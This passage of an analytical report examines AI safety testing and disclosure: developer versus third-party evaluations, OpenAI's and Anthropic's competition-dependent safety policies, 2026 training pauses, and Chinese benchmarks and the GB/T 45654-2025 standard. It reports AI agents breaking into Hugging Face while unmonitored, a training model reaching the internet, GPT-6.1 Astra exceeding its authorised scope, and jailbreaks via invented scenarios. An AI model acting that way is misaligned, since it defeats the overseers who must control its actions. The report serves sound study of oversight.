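SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, and nobody else appears to have counted their releases in the same way. Anyone claiming that Chinese developers publish less by some multiple would need a list of every American release since 2021, including small variants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish system cards or similar reports for some major launches, but the share of all their releases that come with one is unknown.

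The closest 2026 comparison comes from Stanford HAI's AI Index, which checks whether leading developers report results on selected public benchmarks. Almost all of them report results on capability tests such as SWE-bench, a coding test, but most of the index's table entries for tests of safety, fairness and similar subjects are empty. AI News reports that only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of these tests, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which measures how well a model resists jailbreaks.

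This gap is consistent with the interviews, because a developer that relies on its own tests would leave these cells blank. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compares documentation from five American developers and finds that OpenAI's report on GPT-5 has the most extensive safety sections, which cover biological risks, cybersecurity, deception and red-teaming by several outside organisations. Anthropic's report on Claude 4.5 has the most detail on individual systems, including tests of how models behave as agents. The best-documented American models therefore come with plenty of safety evidence, but readers often can't compare one company's results with another's.

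Across a wider range of models, safety documentation is patchier. In a review of 100 model cards, the short documents that accompany a release, *AI Transparency Atlas* found technical categories in more than 90% of cards and safety-critical ones often in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that safety language depends more on who made a model than on how popular it is. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thorough the documentation was. If users avoided poorly documented models, the popular ones would probably have better cards. Many safety sections include a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" but don't describe a test.

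Safety reporting can also have gaps on a single hazard. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) examined the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators, looking for tests related to child sexual abuse material. Only the documents for OpenAI's two Sora models had dedicated sections on the subject. The cards for Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 included no such evaluation, and Midjourney and Grok Imagine had no card at all. The researchers stress that a missing document doesn't show a missing safeguard. Testing is also legally difficult, since producing such an image can be a crime even in a laboratory. But nearly everyone agrees on this hazard, and it could ruin a company's reputation, so fear of bad publicity evidently doesn't always lead companies to publish tests.

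The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has graded American and Chinese companies on one scale. No company scored above the C range in its December 2025 index, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all scored in the D range, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. The grades cover governance and plans for catastrophic risks as well as testing, so they can't supply what SemiAnalysis left out. The expert panel also praised China's rules on content labelling and incident reporting, which make Chinese firms more accountable on some points.

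### Developers' reports compared with outsiders'

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of first-party and third-party reporting. It covers 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. The researchers checked these for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental costs, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

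A report got 0 for a subject it didn't mention, 1 for a vague statement, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The developers' average probably includes some reports published after release, since the study's quarterly figures imply an average of only about 0.56 for reports at release.

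That gap partly reflects how the researchers found their sources. They found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a paper on bias was almost bound to score well on bias. Such a paper would average at most 3/7, or 0.43, if it also received zeros for the other six subjects. The third-party average must therefore leave out most subjects that a paper didn't cover, whereas a developer gets a zero for any subject it doesn't report on. The comparison shows that outsiders explain their tests well and that developers often report nothing, but not that a developer's test is worse than an outsider's test of the same thing. Reuel and colleagues also scored only how fully a report described an evaluation, so a bad test could get a 3 if it was described well.

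Because the study applied one scale to every developer, it allows a rough comparison between countries:

| Developer | Sensitive content | Bias | Privacy | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.29 | 1.47 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| Baichuan (China) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
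| Z.ai (China) | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.0 | 0.29 |

DeepSeek's overall score is slightly higher than OpenAI's, mainly because DeepSeek discloses more about what its models cost. On sensitive content, the Chinese companies are close to OpenAI and Anthropic. But the table is a poor guide to safety testing as a whole because it leaves out biological and cyber risks, on which the leading American companies publish a lot. National differences in disclosure evidently depend on the hazard, which can't be seen from a single percentage such as 3.6%.

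Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting had declined over time, especially on bias and environmental impact. Meta published detailed bias evaluations for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release. The average reporting score across all developers fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to 0.66 in the third, the last quarter in the study, but that quarter included only 11 models, so the rise could reflect which companies happened to release one. Models from government organisations had the lowest average of any sector, at 0.36, compared with 0.56 for industry and 0.77 for academia, so public ownership doesn't seem to guarantee fuller reporting.

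To find out why companies report so little, the researchers interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One said evaluations run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies avoid publishing environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. Anka Reuel co-led both this study and the earlier one that interviewed benchmark users, so the two aren't fully independent, but the participants in this one describe the companies' motives more directly.

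The interviews also provide some of the first direct testimony that concern about brand damage affects which harms companies test. Developers covered sensitive content more consistently than any other subject. One interviewee said that companies concentrate on toxicity because they worry about their reputations, and that bias and unequal performance seem less likely to embarrass them. Another said that methods for measuring sensitive content are better developed than those for most of the other subjects. Both may be right, but difficulty of measurement can't explain why companies largely stopped reporting environmental costs, since measuring electricity use hadn't become any harder.

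Politics, like embarrassment, can affect which safety results companies publish. An interviewee from a for-profit developer said of bias that "given the current political climate", it was "something we downplay". This is one person's account, and the published quotation doesn't name the company or the country. If the account is accurate, a government can have this effect without writing a benchmark or passing a rule.

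## Testing time and release decisions under competition

Companies that use their own tests to decide what to release need to allow enough time for those tests to find problems. A company racing its competitors has a reason to cut that time.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that the tests had also become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but a few days for newer models, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

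These eight articles all repeat one newspaper report, so they don't confirm one another. The number of days OpenAI spent testing is a poor measure of how well it tested, because it probably had to invent many of its tests for GPT-4 and could reuse them later. The tester's complaint is better evidence than that number, because people who do the testing can judge whether a week was enough.

Four days after the newspaper report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to this version when a journalist asked about the report. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the accompanying post, explains that OpenAI now improves models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and has built automated tests to match this "faster cadence".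 So OpenAI accepts that testing has to move faster but does not concede that it has become worse.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* promises published results only for "major deployments". If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's own safety leaders, decides. The day before it published the framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Leaving out a full report may have been reasonable if GPT-4.1 was no more dangerous than earlier models, but outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for that. Reports can also come late. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model became available, and most of the Chinese safety results that SemiAnalysis counted also appeared after launch.

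The new framework also changed which hazards can delay a release. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. To be tracked, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and deals with it through usage rules and misuse investigations instead. Nothing shows that competition caused this change. But because a tracked risk must be measurable, a hazard without a good test is less likely to delay a product, although OpenAI keeps a separate list of such hazards for further research.

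### Safety rules that depend on competitors

If another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own safeguards for that kind of danger. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

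Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI normally requires an 8. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that score 3, OpenAI could lower its requirement to 4. If a second rival then releases one with safeguards that score 1, OpenAI could lower its requirement to 2. OpenAI's lower limit therefore depends on the least careful developer of a dangerous model.

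The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent such a slide. It is easiest to meet when criminals can already get the same help from the rival's model, because strict safeguards at OpenAI would then protect few people. But OpenAI's product could have many more users or be slightly more useful to an attacker, and OpenAI itself judges whether the condition holds. Apart from the clause, the Safety Advisory Group considers, among other factors, how much risk other companies' models already pose when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

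Under the clause, a rival's release could change the safeguards OpenAI applies in response to a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge, but it wouldn't change the test or the score.

OpenAI appears not to have replaced the April 2025 text, although it had expected to update it before any model reached Critical, the framework's higher danger level. In August 2026 the company said it would revise the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the 2025 announcement. The company had, however, tightened its security in the meantime. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal duties such as those under the EU AI Act. It describes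 the older framework as covering the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Lowering those voluntary safeguards wouldn't release OpenAI from its legal duties.

Anthropic's rules changed more in 2026. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy set out the safety measures needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. The policy applied regardless of what competitors did. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it with plans that the company expects to carry out alone and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety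 research on the strongest models.

The new commitments depend on where Anthropic stands relative to its competitors. Most of them apply to "highly capable" models, a term that at first meant models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
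| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Matching or exceeding their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Competitors are close and at least one has weak safety measures | No specific commitment | Anthropic decides |

The last row follows from the other three but isn't in the policy. It describes the situation in which competitive pressure against safety would be strongest. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that the company would strongly consider pausing even in situations its commitments don't cover. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a clarification, saying it had always been free to pause. The July version also narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. A model no longer qualifies if overall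 AI progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools.

If Anthropic makes a decision that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some directors, must approve it. The company must also publish a comparison with its competitors. These requirements make it harder for one executive to use competition as an excuse, though everyone who approves the decision still belongs to or oversees the company.

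Both companies would need evidence about their rivals' safety to apply these rules. A public benchmark run on every major model could supply some of it, though neither rule mentions one. Competitors would then have a new interest in one another's scores. Under OpenAI's clause, for example, a rival's bad result could help justify weaker safeguards at OpenAI, which is a reason not to let OpenAI write such a benchmark alone.

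### Pauses in 2026 and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Constantin cites OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company hadn't been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company stopped training again in September.

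| What OpenAI held back | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach and early signs of Astra's hacking ability |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same reasons |
| Training and evaluation of its strongest models | 11 days | On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a network misconfiguration |
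| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | Results of internal safety tests |

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic reported in August that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

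These decisions are evidence that competing companies do not always release first and test later. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, and says that its new requirements slow down releases.

But the pauses followed serious incidents, when OpenAI was under pressure from the press and the public as well as from competitors. They were also short, and it's unclear whether OpenAI would have accepted a delay long enough to lose its lead. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence because it affected a product OpenAI had planned to release in October. Even so, by December Gray Swan's tracker had results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from OpenAI, which benefits from a reputation for caution.

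### Whether a public benchmark has stopped a release

No company appears to have said publicly that it canceled a release because of a score on a public safety benchmark. GPT-6.1 Astra failed internal tests, and the training pauses followed security incidents.

Fixed tests can inform OpenAI's release decisions, but they don't determine them. Before release, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every model the framework covers, having chosen in advance the scores that suggest a model may be dangerous. The Safety Advisory Group then considers the results alongside other evidence, such as how reliable the tests are, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A public benchmark could be one of the automated tests, and a bad score could lead to further investigation.

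Anthropic moved away from fixed tests in October 2024, after finding that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Since then it has required an argument, based on whatever evidence is available, that a model is far enough from a dangerous level of capability. This approach is more flexible but harder for outsiders to check. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

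*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the policies of xAI and the coding company Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most others. A numerical limit on a benchmark score lets outsiders check whether a company followed its own rule. It also gives the company a reason to choose an easy benchmark, set a lenient limit or train its model for the test. If more companies used benchmarks this way, they would have much more to gain from helping to write them.

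Public benchmarks rarely stop a release, partly because outsiders usually can't test a model until it is public. The developer can run a public benchmark earlier, but with AILuminate it could use only the practice prompts, because it can't order the official test.

Public benchmarks may have an effect even though there is no known case. A company might delay a launch for a week after a bad score, fix the problem and never mention it. The late-working team that Hardy and colleagues heard about changed its model in response to the test without stopping the release, and the public would see only the better score.

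### How quickly models and tests change

MLCommons released version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark about 13 months after announcing its working group. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the leading model on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many capability tests, changed about every seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would have changed roughly eight times while MLCommons was building AILuminate.

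The same figures show why long tests are unattractive to a company in a race. If OpenAI still spent six months testing each model, as it did with GPT-4, the lead would change three or four times before it could release the model. A one-week test takes up a seventh of the average interval between changes of lead. OpenAI's two training pauses, of 14 and 11 days, together lasted about half that interval.

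Seven weeks is an average across the industry, so any one company usually has longer between its own major releases. A new leading model may be only slightly better than the last one, and greater capability doesn't necessarily create a new hazard. Benchmarks can also be reused on new models. A question about how to poison someone can test next year's chatbot as well as this year's, if developers haven't trained on it.

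The slow pace matters more when models start doing new things. AILuminate's 12 hazards suit a chatbot that answers single questions, but they barely cover the risks from an agent that can break into another company's computers. A consortium that needs more than a year to agree on definitions, hire suppliers and write prompts may finish a test for such risks after the product has reached millions of people. A single company could probably write one faster because it doesn't need other organizations to agree. Companies may therefore write the tests for fast-moving hazards alone.

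Outside reviewers of Anthropic's decisions face a similar problem. The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months instead of with each release, but it discusses significantly more capable models separately. When it arranges an outside review, it sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board, then asks for public comments within 30 days. Those comments could arrive 37 days after the board received the report, which is most of the seven weeks. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board's own review.

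Brundage and colleagues propose that how often something is checked should depend on how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, less often. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and automated monitoring would cover whatever changes from day to day. Audit conclusions would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held. AILuminate's rules for advertised grades already do something similar.

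### Does haste favour short, automated tests?

Critics of fast releases could argue that haste affects which tests a company runs as well as how long it spends on them. On this view, a company with only a week for testing would choose tests that are short, automated and limited to a single question and answer. The evidence differs for each of these features.

The evidence is strongest for automation, because OpenAI itself says it built automated tests to keep up with more frequent model updates. It still uses what it calls deep dives, which include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. OpenAI runs the automated tests on every covered model, but the Safety Advisory Group decides which ones need a deep dive.

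That order could let dangerous models through without expert testing. If a model stays below the warning level on the automated tests, the group may conclude that it isn't dangerous and recommend no further action. If the tests caught nine out of ten dangerous models and experts examined only those that were flagged, they would never examine the tenth. The group can also order a deep dive after a low score, and OpenAI says it uses deep dives to check that the automated tests measure the right things. How well this works depends on how often it examines models that passed.

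Competition may not be the main reason for automating tests, though. OpenAI mentions a technical reason, its new ability to improve models without a major training run. A company without competitors might automate tests for a product that changes every month just to save money.

Anthropic provides the clearest evidence that lack of time can reduce the quality of tests. Until October 2024, its policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic found that this forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods. One team finished three days late and used the extra time to draw out more of the model's capabilities, which Anthropic says improved the evaluation. The company also found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best one. It extended the interval to six months,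 partly to avoid rushed work.

But that deadline came from Anthropic's own safety policy, not a competitor. It shows that requiring frequent tests can make them shallower, which matters for proposals to respond to faster releases by requiring more testing. It doesn't show how Anthropic would have behaved under pressure from a rival's launch. Anthropic also had a reason to stress the rule's drawbacks, because it was explaining why it had relaxed the rule.

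The claim about single exchanges has little support. Most of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed use them, but many come from universities, which have no product to launch. Automated tests can also be more complex. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons examine how well a model uses tools, for example to order ingredients online, and Anthropic's Petri tests models in whole conversations. A company in a hurry could run tests like these overnight once they exist. Haste may therefore matter most when a company needs a new test, because building a realistic one takes longer than writing a list of questions.

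To measure the effect of competition, a researcher would need to know how long each model spent in testing, which tests it took and what rivals released in the weeks before. The researcher could then check whether the same developer ran fewer expert tests when a competitor had just taken the lead than at other times. System cards list many of the tests but rarely the time spent on them.

OpenAI's slowdown after July 2026 is the closest example of the opposite case, in which a developer takes more time. The company began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and to prepare safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). It also had its strongest models repeatedly try to escape from their test environments. These measures are more demanding than a list of prompts, which is consistent with the idea that more time leads to better tests. But OpenAI had also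 just learned from the Hugging Face breach what its earlier tests and monitoring had missed, and that would have been a reason to improve them even without slowing down.

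## China's state institutes and the companies that help write their tests

In China, state institutes write tests for the whole industry and ask companies to help, whereas American developers mostly decide for themselves which tests to run on a model before release. On 13 July 2026, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which is under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), invited companies and experts to help it build a safety benchmark. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that applications were due on Tuesday, apparently the day after the notice appeared. Such a short deadline would favour organisations that already knew about the project.

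The centre wants to test generative AI on six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It also plans to cover 31 specific risks in five categories. People would oversee automated stress tests and fuzzing, in which a program feeds a model large numbers of varied inputs to see what makes it fail. The tests are meant to find hallucinations (confident false statements), data leaks and jailbreaks, among other things.

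The centre's stated reason is that existing frameworks are inadequate and a standard testing platform would support industry compliance. AILuminate, by contrast, grades chatbots mainly for buyers.

*大模型安全测评基准共建行动正式启动* (朱, 2026) reports that the centre was looking for "co-building units", a term that could cover a company that writes hundreds of questions as well as one that only lends its name. There seems to be no public list of the organisations it admitted, and the centre doesn't appear to have published any test items or results since.

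### The national standard and its 31 risks

China also has a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and lists 31 risks in five categories. It is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The authorities issued the standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. The "T" in GB/T means it is recommended, not compulsory, but its drafters meant it to support the filing and registration of AI services. It is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

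| Category | Risks | Examples | Fewest test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 100 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, invading privacy | 140 |
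| Failing the needs of specific services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers, for example in medicine | 40 |

The last column is the number of risks multiplied by the minimum number of questions per risk, which is 50 in the first two categories and 20 in the others.

The research centre very probably took its 31 risks from this standard, although neither Chen nor 朱 says so. The numbers match, the benchmark is meant for compliance, and the centre helped to draft the standard. But the six dimensions don't correspond exactly to the five categories. Robustness, meaning how well a model withstands attacks and odd inputs, isn't among the 31 risks. The centre may be combining an existing list of forbidden content with new ways to get models to produce it.

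If so, companies had their best chance to influence the choice of hazards before the notice appeared. By July 2026, the open questions were how to word the test items, who would judge the answers, what would count as a pass and who would see the results.

### Twenty-three companies among the drafters

Twenty-three of the 41 organisations that drafted the standard are companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and iFlytek all build language models. Oppo makes phones, Beike runs a property platform, and China Mobile is a state-owned telephone company. Qihoo, Sangfor and Topsec sell security products. Tencent, ByteDance and Zhipu, which also develop leading models, aren't on the list.

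The other 18 drafters are eight universities, six state bodies and four research institutes or laboratories. One of the state bodies is the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the ministry that runs the police. CAICT, the state institute with its own safety benchmark, isn't among the drafters.

Companies make up most of the list, but they may not have controlled the text. The list doesn't show who voted or who proposed what, and a state standards institute comes first, possibly because it led the work.

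Some of the requirements are also inconvenient for developers, who have to reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy" and get people's consent before training on their personal information. The 31 risks include intellectual property, as AILuminate's hazards do. They also include two risks that AILuminate doesn't cover, the use of algorithms or data for unfair competition and grossly inaccurate answers from a medical service.

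CSET, the American research centre that translated the standard, notes that the final version gives much more detail than an earlier draft on good practice, including on personal data and copyright. This is evidence against companies having used their seats to weaken the standard. But CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because competition among Chinese developers is fierce. If companies shared that doubt, they had little reason to oppose the measures.

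The published drafts could provide better evidence. CSET has translated the February 2024 technical document on which the standard is based, a May 2024 draft and the final text. Comparing the three could show whether the changes made the standard easier or harder for the companies involved to meet. It wouldn't show who asked for each change, but even this comparison isn't possible for AILuminate's consensus decisions, because there is no public record of the proposals.

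### Question banks and a 90% pass mark

The standard explains how to build a bank of test questions but doesn't contain any itself. The bank must have at least 2,000 questions, cover all 31 risks, and be updated at least once a month. When a tester samples a service's answers, at least 90% of them must be free of all 31 risks.

The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 of the bank's 2,000 questions, and whoever writes the bank can assign the other 870 freely. A developer writing its own bank could fill those 870 places with questions that its chatbot always handles well. With a pass mark of 90%, the chatbot could then fail 200 of the 1,130 required questions, or about 18%, and still pass, if the tester's sample has the same mix as the bank. Regulators and outside testers may use other questions, because the standard is also a reference for them, which would limit the benefit of an easy bank.

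Twenty questions are too few to measure a chatbot's failure rate on a single hazard precisely. If a chatbot answers all 20 questions on privacy acceptably, its true failure rate on such questions could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With 50 questions, that upper limit would be about 6%. The standard therefore measures discrimination more precisely than invasions of privacy, even if both matter equally to the people affected.

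The wording of questions can matter more than their number. *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布* (沈, 2026) describes a test of 38 Chinese and foreign models by the data company Dongbi and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. The team wrote 313 high-risk questions about science and technology. Asking for harmful content outright succeeded 7.6% of the time. Placing the request in an invented scenario succeeded 51.3% of the time, and adding examples of the desired answer raised this to 53.8%.

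Under the standard's pass mark, the average model in that test would pass if the bank contained only direct requests (92.4% acceptable) and fail badly if it contained only invented scenarios (48.7%). These figures are only a rough guide, because the two tests grade answers differently. But the standard specifies the number of questions for each risk much more precisely than their difficulty, so a developer that writes its own bank can choose how difficult to make it.

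The standard also limits excessive caution. It recommends one bank of at least 500 questions that a chatbot should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. AILuminate addresses this only with a usage rule against refusing everything.

### Political content in the same score

China's standard puts inciting subversion, harming the national image and promoting terrorism in the same risk category. Most countries would want a chatbot to avoid promoting terrorism, but "harming the national image" could cover accurate reporting about a scandal.

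The standard requires more questions for political risks. It sets a minimum of 50 for harm to the national image and 20 for danger to someone's physical or mental health. It also recommends a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. The library has to cover only the first two risk categories, with at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first and 100 for each risk in the second. Developers are supposed to update it every week.

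The bank of questions that a chatbot should answer covers China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot can't pass by refusing to talk about politics. It has to discuss these subjects without saying anything that falls under the 31 risks. A developer therefore has to train its model on acceptable answers, which takes more work than building a filter that blocks political keywords.

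A single pass rate hides this mixture. If one chatbot gives 100 unacceptable answers about national security on a 2,000-question test, and another gives 100 that invade people's privacy or endanger their health, both score 95%. A Chinese regulator may care about both equally, but a hospital or a foreign buyer would need the results for each category, which the 90% pass-rate rule doesn't require.

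Some of CAICT's published findings are ambiguous for the same reason. In a joint test with Ant Group, a financial technology company, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model involved "sensitive categories". According to ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, CAICT called this a new type of content security risk. The figure doesn't show whether the reasoning concerned explosives or politics.

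At least the 31 risks are public. If the tester also publishes results for each risk, a reader who considers the political rules illegitimate can ignore them and see how a chatbot did on the rest.

### CAICT and its industry alliance

CAICT, an institute under MIIT, launched a safety benchmark with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) in April 2024, before the ministry's research centre called existing frameworks inadequate. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (IT之家, 2025) reports that CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat and that CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general.

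The alliance's other work gives an idea of how its projects start. In June 2026, CAICT began setting up a working group on tokens, the units of text by which AI services charge their customers. The 22 organisations involved from the start included Huawei Cloud, Baidu's cloud business and three state-owned telephone companies, according to the industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026), and CAICT then invited others to join. If the alliance's safety work starts the same way, large companies can influence a plan before smaller ones hear of it.

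Companies take part in the benchmark by registering their products for a round of tests. CAICT scheduled its first tests of 2026 for June and July and planned to issue certificates and publish results afterward. The tests cover the safety of coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for developing large models. Another test checks how well AI agents automate security work, so it mainly evaluates them as security products. ChinAI's account doesn't include the score needed to earn a certificate.

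The most detailed results date from July 2025, when CAICT published its ratings of 15 models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek:

| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT published ratings that put 11 of the 15 models at medium or high risk, which it would hardly have done if it wanted only to please its alliance's members. But it leaves names out of most of the results it reports, so a company that wanted to avoid the two high-risk models would have trouble identifying them. Withholding names may encourage developers to submit weak models, from which CAICT can learn more. It also removes most of the embarrassment that might make developers fix those models.

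Other results lack a baseline. CAICT reported that attacks led to a "200% surge" in harmful answers from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025. That means harmful answers tripled, which could be from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

It is unclear whether the benchmark's scope has changed. The first version, in April 2024, included a model's "appeal for power" and its "inclination for anti-humanity", which resemble what Western researchers test as power-seeking. At the end of 2024, CAICT tested 16 models against prompt injection and similar attacks. Its results for early 2025 covered only hallucinations. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Ding took this as a sign that the scope was shrinking, but later withdrew the conclusion because he had missed the coding tests.

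CAICT (2026) says in its AI safety governance report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, that the alliance's benchmark covers content safety, data safety and ethics, and includes image-to-text and text-to-image tests. The benchmark is meant to help companies stay within legal limits. This scope is fairly narrow, but it may have widened since, because the same report includes version 2.0 of a testing framework.

In that report, CAICT complains that the industry has no authoritative benchmark and no platform that leading companies run and smaller ones join. As a result, one tester's scores can't be compared with another's. The research centre's invitation six months later looks like a response, although it could also leave MIIT with two institutes running overlapping tests.

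### SuperCLUE-Safety and other tests that stalled

A benchmark without a state institute behind it had trouble lasting. SuperCLUE, a leading Chinese benchmarking group, published SuperCLUE-Safety in September 2023. Ding checked it and two other Chinese safety benchmarks in mid-2025:

| Benchmark | Makers | Started | Latest update Ding found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCLUE-Safety | SuperCLUE group | September 2023 | January 2024 |
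| Flames | Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University | November 2023 | December 2023 |
| AI Safety Benchmark | CAICT and its industry alliance | April 2024 | May 2025, with new results every quarter |

Over the same period, SuperCLUE updated its other benchmarks at least weekly. It evidently had the staff to maintain a safety test but assigned them to other tests, perhaps because developers and readers cared more about capability.

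CAICT's longer record supports the argument that company participation keeps a benchmark in use. Ding partly credits the alliance for the regular updates because it gets companies to take part. But three benchmarks are too few to separate this effect from that of state funding or CAICT's official status. Flames also had a state-backed laboratory among its makers and still stopped after a month. Developers may have kept running the dormant tests without telling the makers.

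An old score can still be useful for publicity. Ding found a September 2024 article praising the results of Oppo's model, AndesGPT, on SuperCLUE-Safety. By then, the benchmark's makers had not added a batch of models for eight months, so readers were comparing AndesGPT with older models.

SuperCLUE also moved closer to the state in December 2024, when it published a security benchmark called DSPSafeBench with the police ministry's Third Research Institute, one of the drafters of the national standard. DSPSafeBench includes jailbreak attacks, which makes it more demanding than a list of direct questions, but the institute's main business is law enforcement.

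### Commercial reasons to take part

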